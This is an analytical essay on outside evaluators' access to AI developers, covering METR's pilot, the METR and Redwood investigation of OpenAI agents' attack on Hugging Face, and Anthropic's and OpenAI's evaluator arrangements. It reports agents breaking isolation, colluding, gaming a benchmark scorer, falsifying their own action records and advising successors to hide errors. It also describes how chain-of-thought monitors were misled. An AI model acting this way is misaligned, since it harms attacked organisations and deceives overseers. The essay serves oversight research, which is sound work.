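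The pilot assessed companies during a fixed period, regardless of their release plans, so it could cover models that only their staff were using. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) claims that broad and deep access let METR state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. For example, METR learned from information about the models' architecture that each company's best model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without its written chain of thought.

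Some of the evidence was weaker. The companies told METR that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible, but METR knew from its 2025 review that a company can answer this kind of question incorrectly and discover the mistake only when somebody asks for details.

The companies had no right to approve or veto the public report, which was an improvement on the March review, which Anthropic could have blocked. Each company still controlled which facts about itself the report could include, so it could remove some of the reasons for an unwelcome conclusion, but it couldn't stop METR from publishing that conclusion.

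As a safeguard when companies redact information, METR used a redaction summary statement, in which an evaluator says whether the removed information mattered to its conclusions. For the pilot, METR stated that none of the additional redacted information was important, except where it explicitly noted otherwise in the report. If a company removed something important, METR could qualify the statement or note the gap in the text. A reader who trusts METR can then accept the conclusions without seeing all the evidence behind them, but can't learn from the statement how much was removed.

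### What METR conceded about the pilot

METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Companies could redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that companies had removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and that the report did not note these removals.

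An accurate summary statement can still leave readers worse off. METR judged what was important after it had seen everything and made up its mind, when one more supporting example may have seemed dispensable. A sceptical reader who hasn't seen the rest could need that example to be persuaded. Anthropic's 2025 report handled this better by marking every cut where it occurred, so readers knew which arguments had gaps.

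METR also admitted that needing good working relationships with the companies had affected the pilot's design and some of its own judgements. Donors fund METR's work, but only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies.

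Leaving out a weak and marginal claim does little harm in itself, but if METR was stricter about unflattering claims than flattering ones, the omissions would all favour the companies. Avoiding comparisons between companies seems more harmful. If one company monitors its agents much less carefully than the other three, a report on the industry may not reveal which one, and that company will face less public pressure to improve.

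METR stands by its conclusions despite these problems, and nothing it has published suggests that a company dictated a finding. METR disclosed the problems voluntarily, and outsiders would have had trouble discovering most of them otherwise. They are still reasons to treat the report as the work of an evaluator that wanted companies to work with it again.

### How silent exit could bias the results

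A company could leave the pilot silently at any time before it approved the use of any of its non-public information. METR wrote the private reports before that approval, so a company could read METR's findings about it before deciding whether to stay. METR does not say that any company left, but more than the four companies named in the report may have started the pilot.

Suppose that METR finds a serious problem at a proportion $p$ of the companies that begin an assessment. A company with such a problem leaves with probability $q$, and the others always stay. The expected proportion of starters that stay and have a serious problem is $p(1-q)$, while the proportion that stay at all is $1-pq$. Among the companies that the public reads about, the proportion with a serious problem is therefore roughly

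$$\frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

If ten companies begin a review, four have serious problems, and two of those four leave silently, the public learns about only eight companies, two of which have serious problems. The rate of serious problems appears to be 25%, but the true rate is 40%. Even readers who know that companies may leave silently can't correct for this, because they would also see 25% if no company had left and the true rate were 25%.

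Departures can bias the rate in this way because a company has most reason to leave when the findings are bad. If companies left for unrelated reasons, such as staff being too busy, the public would learn about fewer companies but the rate would not be biased in this way. The effect is particularly serious for a report on the worst that agents could plausibly do across an industry, since the departure of one company with unusually poor safeguards could change the main conclusion.

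METR could reduce the problem by publishing how many companies began and how many left, without naming them. In the example, readers would know that two of the ten had left and that two of the remaining eight had serious problems, so the true number must be between two and four. But there are few leading AI developers, so people might guess who had left, and a company that feared this might refuse to take part.

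The option of silent exit can also affect a report even when nobody uses it. An evaluator that argues too hard over a redaction risks losing the company's cooperation and everything it has learned there, so it has a reason to give way on smaller points. METR's high bar for contesting redactions is what one would expect under such terms.

This was probably a reasonable concession to get four competitors to take part in a first attempt. It is harder to justify in later rounds, because companies can see from the first report what they are agreeing to. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and called for clearer standards on what companies should disclose to the assessor and to the public.

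## METR and Redwood's six days inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine an attack its AI agents had already carried out on Hugging Face, whereas METR's pilot with four companies was about what agents might do. OpenAI had been testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in environments that were supposed to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

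### The terms

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who worked for METR under contract. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on its premises that evening.

OpenAI chose the period METR and Redwood could investigate, 26 June to 13 July. It told METR that a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's evidence supports the end date, but checking the start date was out of scope. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary on Redwood's website, gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

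The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six closely resemble questions METR had published the day before in a proposal for investigating such incidents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

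METR found that the test itself contributed to the behaviour. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break into in the way the task demands, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher mentioned that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took requests from each other, but METR could not follow this up. Readers therefore learn much more about the test's role than about any role OpenAI's training played.

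The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. (METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in a separate pilot that summer.)

METR took no payment but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models. OpenAI promised at the start that METR could describe the scope and main terms of the work, and kept the right to redact any other non-public information. When OpenAI cut something, the two sides looked for wording they could both accept, and METR added a redaction summary statement like the one in its pilot. OpenAI also commented on matters other than confidentiality, and METR made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. OpenAI drew on METR's findings for its own report. METR did not see that report before both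 reports came out on 26 August, and could not check its claims.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back, and each time they had more to work with.

| Visit | Agent transcripts | Entries from the message board | Limit on AI analysis, in tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million | 40 million |
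| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 1.2 million | 180 million |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1.2 million | 400 million |

Each transcript records one agent's actions and raw chain of thought. OpenAI's staff picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of steps in the break-in. The full set of message-board entries arrived late on the last day of the first visit, and METR wrote in its first draft that it could not draw confident conclusions.

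On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a list of the broader data it would need to be sure it had seen everything relevant. It offered to go ahead without this data as long as the report described the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying a complete set would take substantially longer to assemble, but it invited the team back to ask how staff had compiled the existing data.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing. They took a random sample of messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. Three of the 15 came from agents whose transcripts they had. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere between 4% and 48%, so OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages. It could trace a quarter of them and estimated the true share at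 roughly 30%.

The draft METR submitted on 7 August was therefore based on less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI confirmed the problem with its own larger test, gathered a fuller set of transcripts and invited the team back a third time, when it could have let METR publish the draft with a caveat. This is probably the best evidence that OpenAI wanted the investigation to succeed.

For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. Staff had found them with a plain text search for the location of the message board, limited to 7–13 July. The earlier selection had depended on which signs of a break-in OpenAI's staff thought to look for. The text search was an improvement because an outsider can work out what it would miss.

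The report changed a great deal as a result. METR could now see who had written and read each message, so it could reconstruct how the agents' joint projects developed. It discovered that some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. It also found that a word used all over the message board, which the investigators had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of an agent. All the graphs in the published report and most of its analysis come from the larger set. If OpenAI had kept to the planned two days, the published report would have been much thinner.

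### What else OpenAI provided, and what it kept closed

The 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files, came from a store of about 20 million. METR pieced them together into more than 70,000 messages and files. It did not work directly with the other 18.8 million entries, but examined them with an OpenAI researcher, partly through a random sample, and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

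The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, whom METR describes as forthcoming. They used about $400,000 in credits, presumably nearly all of it to have AI read the data. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse interfered at first because the transcripts were full of hacking, so OpenAI had to give the team a version of its GPT-5.6 Sol model without those filters.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls the "highly-persistent internal model". METR could read what these agents had written but could not run the model. OpenAI said its own researchers could not run it either, because it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. This was an understandable precaution, but it meant the team could not test whether the model would have stopped, or gone further, if its instructions had been slightly different.

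METR had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. It could not investigate anything outside the agreed dates, which excluded a lot of the agents' activity. OpenAI's staff had said at a security conference in August that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that they kept compromising the company's own systems after 13 July. Whether the agents had attacked other companies for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face was also out of scope.

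The investigators saw raw chain of thought throughout, but readers of the public report see little of it. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 excerpts. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public version to thirty, and METR replaced some of the others with marked paraphrases. Many of the original excerpts are clipped and ambiguous, and METR says it was sometimes unsure what they meant. Readers can't check its interpretation of the paraphrased excerpts against the original wording. OpenAI also cut some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

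### How METR checked that the data were complete

METR repeated its test with the larger set. It drew 100 random messages from 7–13 July, excluding files, and had AI agents search the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, they found the agent, or a script it had written, but not the action, and one message remained unexplained.

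METR concludes that agents in its dataset were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample alone doesn't quite establish this, because 99 successes in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 94.6% to just under 100%. The way OpenAI selected the transcripts also supports the claim, because a search for the board's location should have turned up anyone who used it.

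METR estimates that its transcripts captured a lower share of the activity itself, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts are missing a stretch of activity. The 93 exact matches give an interval of about 86% to 97%. A separate estimate, based on how often the agents' environments reset and lost part of the record, was consistent with this.

The test can only show whether the transcripts cover the message board. It would miss an agent that communicated elsewhere, and METR found that agents had used other channels. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the same internal system. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully. METR also could not rule out that agents had tampered with the evidence, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control over the system to alter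 the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, because it saw agents try to delete messages but never succeed. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of actions. Those METR noticed were small and obvious tests, but METR points out that better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

### Why AI did most of the reading

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even one million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours, and the three investigators had six days. They gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many messages and selected passages themselves and spot-checked the rest where they could.

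The investigators relied on Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack by running about 5% of the agents. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it described a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was either. Another AI agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first account might have been too harsh. METR did not catch Sol lying but isn't confident it would have noticed if Sol had lied. The analysis agents also made ordinary mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

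The best-known finding is that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Early accounts said they were stealing the answers. METR had AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The AI tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or for other agents' records. When it had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. METR had no time to inspect these labels in detail. The finding is probably right, since many agents had already worked out the answers or decided that their tasks were impossible, but a different classifier could easily have produced different proportions. METR also estimated that at least 20% of agents were interested in altering their own transcripts under a strict definition, and around 50% under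 looser ones.

METR is right that an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available without AI. That is also an argument for allowing more time, because METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

### METR's own proposal as a yardstick

On 28 July, METR proposed that companies systematically log incidents of AI misbehaviour and have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the most serious ones. METR had already documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* sets out the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it would need.

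| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Which models took part, and under what conditions | In scope |
| How the agents' reasoning developed | In scope |
| Whether agents deceived people or colluded | In scope |
| Which safeguards were active | METR could report that the cyber filters were off, but not assess safeguards |
| Whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances | Excluded |
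| Whether training caused the behaviour | Excluded |
| Whether the planned fixes would work | Excluded |
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Nearly complete transcripts for one week, after two incomplete sets |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data | None |
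| Retraining without parts of the data, to find which parts mattered | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, spread over less than three weeks |

OpenAI agreed to nearly everything on the list that helps establish what happened, but to almost nothing that would help explain why it happened or show whether it could happen again. METR had written that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner, and this one did, four weeks after the agreement. A second, fuller investigation would have to answer the remaining questions, but the terms METR published include no commitment to one.

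### Was it independent?

Some critics replied online that the terms made independence impossible. OpenAI picked the dates and could veto any question. It withheld the model behind most of the activity and could cut any non-public fact from the report. It could also take public credit for inviting outsiders in, then refuse access after the next incident if it disliked the result. One critic wanted the sort of access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates US accidents. Another argued that METR should have withdrawn publicly once it learned that agents had begun coordinating before the period it could study.

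The complaint about scope is hard to answer. Even good answers to the investigators' seven questions could not show anyone outside OpenAI whether the company's safeguards had been reasonable or its repairs adequate. The suspicion that OpenAI shaped the findings has less evidence behind it. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. The published text is unflattering, and METR lists the excluded topics. But a reader can't tell which changes of emphasis and tone came from OpenAI.

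Withdrawing would also have had a drawback, since it would have left the public with only OpenAI's own report. As Forlini notes, that report omits the prompt that the agents received and gives only a hypothetical example of their messages. METR described the instructions in general terms and printed many real messages.

METR partly anticipated the criticism in a footnote. As in its pilot, it wanted to stay on good terms with the company, and it also wants to reduce the disincentives to sharing information about incidents voluntarily. The investigators knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and METR admits that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its substantive claims. Both METR and Greenblatt call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

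The reply is partly a concession to the critics, but the worry behind it has some merit. No company had to let METR in, and without the invitation there would have been no outside report to criticise. Other companies could follow OpenAI's example by sharing 80 hand-picked transcripts for two days or by handing over everything that a simple search turns up, so how good a precedent it sets depends on which they copy.

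### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which Claude models reached the internet during hacking tests and broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic said METR would carry out an outside review. According to Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line*, METR would have access to all transcripts and be able to query the models.

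Assembling transcripts for METR's review led Anthropic's staff to a fourth case in August, before METR had published anything. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out a break-in in January, and the transcripts showing it were not caught by Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and reported no further cases as serious.

On 9 September Anthropic announced that it had signed an agreement with METR covering all four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports the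 same terms.

Anthropic's terms are better than OpenAI's in several respects, and the investigation is smaller. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with a single Claude model working alone for 10 to 34 hours. People could read much of that themselves in eight weeks. METR would need training data to look for root causes, and Anthropic's description of the access doesn't mention it, though the description is not exhaustive. Anthropic searched its own training data and found no single cause.

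Being able to run a model can change the explanation of its behaviour, as it did for Anthropic. In July the company said that its models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation, as they had written in their chains of thought. Its researchers later restarted one of the models, Claude Mythos 5, from various points in its transcript, which they had edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it carry on, and says it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models wrote. METR could not do this kind of experiment with OpenAI's main model, so its account of why those agents acted as they did relies heavily on what they wrote.

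The same analysis is relevant to METR's worry about using AI to read transcripts. Anthropic tested new monitoring software that reads a model's chain of thought after the fact. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the targets as simulated.

The September announcement of the agreement does not specify who controls publication. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic said in October that METR could publish assessments of incidents without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace came out the next day, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes it as separate from the inquiry into the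 break-ins. METR does not appear to have published results from that inquiry yet.

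## Anthropic's three tiers of access for outside evaluators

METR's right to publish its findings on Anthropic's incidents without prior approval followed from a promise that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the leading companies should improve their models more slowly. To verify this, he proposed that each company give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its competitors followed.

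Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. The last task resembles Apollo's proposal for outside reviews of training runs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him saying that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims.

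"Employee-like" is vague, because employees of a large company do not all see the same things. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that Anthropic's standard was the access its own risk-assessment teams have. She adds that the access would be permanent and that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control.

The pledge also addressed information that a company never puts in its reports. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission that, despite hundreds of pages of model cards and risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator with continuing access can look for the omissions. Anthropic had already tried this on a small scale when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal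 agents.

### The October negotiations

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources said both companies still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, 23 days after Amodei's pledge. OpenAI had also endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors in September. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

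Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose that it has made major redactions.

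Neither reply contradicts much of the story. Anthropic did not rule out that the description was accurate for some evaluators, and a company can control a good deal of a report without approving the full text. One contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, so such a clause could cover most of the evidence.

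The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. The remedies under discussion included having a company's employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second rule would do little harm if it applied only to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR could not repeat its pilot with four companies while it had a team at one of them.

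In September, evaluators published a letter setting out their own minimum conditions: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. According to Reuters, METR proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

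METR's conditions would prevent some less obvious ways for a company to control an evaluation. An employee who thinks a safety test was rushed is more likely to say so when no manager is listening, which would be difficult to arrange if company staff observed the evaluators. A company that couldn't veto a report could still delay it until customers had moved on to a newer model. If an evaluator reports finding no problem, readers need to know whether it had the access it needed to look for one.

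### The tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters reports that this is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enough for a narrowly scoped investigation | More information than in the first tier | Roughly what Anthropic's risk-assessment teams have |
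| Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic can require redactions | In effect, by withholding approval | Yes | Yes, if narrowly defined |
| Evaluator can contest redactions publicly | No such right reported | Yes | Yes, without revealing what Anthropic removed |
| Known evaluators | SecureBio | None named | METR |

Anthropic has not said publicly which tier Faculty, Accenture's AI business, belongs to. In September it called Faculty its first embedded evaluator, whose work would include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. But UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far. Anthropic describes its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. It is also in early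 talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic's tiers set both what an evaluator can see and what it can publish, whereas the AL1 to AL3 scale of Charnock and colleagues covers only access. Evaluators with the least access also have the least freedom to publish. This is odd if the aim is to protect secrets, because they have fewer secrets to reveal. Anthropic says new evaluators are still learning how its models operate and building a working relationship. That is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on drafts and correct mistakes, but it can do both without a veto over publication.

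SecureBio published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards. SecureBio therefore has something to gain by pleasing Anthropic in a review that Anthropic can also block. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its findings, and it has experience from testing several of OpenAI's models. The subject does require caution, since a review could contain details that would help someone make a weapon. But Anthropic could remove those details under the second tier's rules without having the power to block the whole review.

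### What METR can see

Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to Anthropic's internal systems. According to UA.News, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This partly meets METR's condition on interviews, though it doesn't guarantee privacy. The arrangement also differs greatly from the investigation at OpenAI, where METR had to request each dataset.

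News reports differ on the limits. Reuters says in its fuller story that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain "off limits". An earlier Reuters version, carried by CNA, lists them as examples of what Anthropic may redact from METR's publications, and includes only "certain" details of architecture. UA.News also describes them as grounds for redaction.

METR can still draw conclusions from material that it may read but not publish, so it matters whether material is closed to METR or only to the public. Privileged documents are probably closed to METR, because sharing them carries legal risk. Customer data may well be closed too, because customers have their own claims to privacy. It is least clear whether METR may see details of the architecture. If METR can see none of the three, each omission leaves different safety questions unanswered.

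Without customer data, METR cannot check how often the safeguards fail in real use. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduces, Amodei says that Anthropic has seen and blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. He also says that the company accepts many false alarms so that it misses very few real threats. METR could test the filters with its own prompts, but real attackers may try things that no tester has thought of. Finding the attempts that got through requires searching customers' ordinary-looking conversations. Excluding customer data matters less for the risk that Anthropic's own agents misbehave inside the company, because most records of their work are not customer data.

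Excluding privileged material makes it harder to learn why Anthropic handled an incident as it did. If its lawyers advised against telling an affected company about a break-in, METR could see that Anthropic had waited, but not the advice. Legal privilege generally protects communications with lawyers and not the underlying facts, so METR should still be able to read the logs of what a model did. A company could abuse the exclusion more easily if it ran its frankest internal reviews through its lawyers.

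Architecture matters most for judging whether a model can hide its reasoning. In its pilot with four companies, METR used information about architecture to conclude that the companies' best models could not reason at length without writing their reasoning down. A future model might pass more of its reasoning from one step to the next as numbers that nobody can read. METR could look for signs of this in the model's behaviour, but without seeing the design it would have to take Anthropic's word that the old conclusion still held. It would also be harder to tell whether a jump in performance came from a new design or from more computing power.

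### A hypothetical disputed redaction

Suppose Anthropic lets METR read about architecture, and METR learns that a new Claude model does some of its reasoning without writing it down. METR plants 100 attempts at sabotage and counts how many Anthropic's monitor catches by reading the chain of thought. The monitor catches 60, down from 95 with the previous model. In a draft report, METR concludes that monitoring is much weaker than Anthropic claims in its risk report, gives the two catch rates, and explains the design that caused the drop.

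Anthropic demands the removal of both the explanation and the catch rates, saying they reveal architecture. METR agrees to remove the explanation but objects to removing the catch rates, because a catch rate describes how well a safeguard works. Under the reported rules, Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto the conclusion. METR can dispute the redactions in public as long as it does not reveal what was redacted. Reuters does not mention anyone who would settle such a dispute, so the catch rates presumably stay out if Anthropic insists.

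The public would learn that METR considers the monitoring much weaker than claimed, that Anthropic removed some evidence, and that METR thinks part of it should have stayed in. It would not learn that the share of missed attempts had risen from 5% to 40%. A rise to 10% might also justify the word "weaker", but it would call for a less drastic response. METR might not even be able to say that the missing evidence was a catch rate, if Anthropic argued that this would reveal the model's unwritten reasoning.

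Even so, a public objection puts pressure on Anthropic. Journalists and legislators can ask about the missing result, and the company may decide that publishing it would do less damage than withholding it. But METR has to be willing to object, and in its pilot METR set a relatively high bar for doing so.

An evaluator in the second tier would have much the same right to object, but with less information it might never discover why the catch rate had fallen. In the first tier, Anthropic could refuse to approve the report, and the public might not hear that anyone had found a problem.

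### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks alongside the employees. This is a good illustration of why a continuing presence helps, because someone who is there every week learns which records exist and whom to ask, and can notice when practice departs from policy.

Bank examiners also have powers that METR lacks. A regulator appoints them, the law requires the bank to cooperate, and the regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR can only report what it finds, but it can publish its reports, whereas US bank examiners' reports are normally confidential. METR's influence depends largely on what the public learns, so redactions could weaken METR more than they would weaken a bank examiner.

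Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic. In comments collected by Global Security Mag, he says that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and wants Anthropic to add embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. But John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement exactly the type of oversight people had been asking for.

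Krell is right that six people will miss things. Suppose Anthropic has five serious weaknesses in different parts of its work, and METR has time to examine a randomly chosen fifth of that work. The expected number of weaknesses it finds is one, and the chance that it misses all five is about

$$(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.33$$

A clean report would therefore be weak evidence that nothing was wrong. METR should do better in practice, because it can start with the most dangerous areas and staff can tell it where to look. Six people working full time for a year would also give it about 1,300 working days, compared with 18 on the premises during the OpenAI investigation.

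Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and more staff would not change that. It says that an evaluator should have expertise in testing frontier models and should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic decides who meets them. It did choose an organisation that had criticised its risk reports, when it could have picked a less experienced one if it had wanted an easy reviewer.

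Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if nobody says so. Amodei promised permanent access, but Anthropic's commitment is voluntary and the company could presumably end it. The evaluators' letter asked for protection from retaliation, but METR's terms, as Reuters describes them, include no such protection. A law could limit the company's power over evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed in November that AI legislation should include embedded evaluators.

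### What METR has published since

As of November 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings that clearly came from the embedded arrangement. Anthropic arranged both METR's October review and its November study of the company's research pace before announcing the broader access. In the review that accompanied the study, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much wider power than it claims under the October terms.

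The November study suggests that the next dispute may be over how far the "narrowly defined" redactions extend. Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from that study, and much of the data it had supplied, such as forecasts and test scores, would not obviously count as customer data, privileged advice or architecture. But CNA gives those categories only as examples, and Anthropic says that information about computing power and training can also be commercially sensitive. If the redactions cover those subjects too, METR's next study of the same question could have many of the same gaps, though METR would be able to contest them publicly.

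## OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Amodei's pledge the same day, 12 September, by promising that OpenAI would have embedded evaluators too. According to Boise State Public Radio, he vowed to give them "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit lab that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that makes tools for analysing models' internals). Each agreement covers a defined project. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

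### The four projects

The first phase focuses on models that are still in training or that only OpenAI's staff use, according to passages thezvi quotes from OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

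| | Question | Systems and data | Length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, code, training data and rewards, records of staff interventions, monitoring systems | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about problems in training? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own software | Not given | Findings as the work progresses |
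| METR | Did OpenAI miss misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records | Not given | Reports to come |
| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the scoring)? | A handful of models with raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December | One report, on released models only |

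Apollo's question has a recent precedent. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions advising future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests find no tendency towards it, that models never attempted it while the company was using them internally, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will check all four at OpenAI and write two reports, one on training and one on the other three claims.

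The claim about internal use is much easier to refute than to establish, because one attempt refutes it. Suppose Apollo reads $n$ randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. The highest rate of attempts still compatible with this at the 95% level is the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

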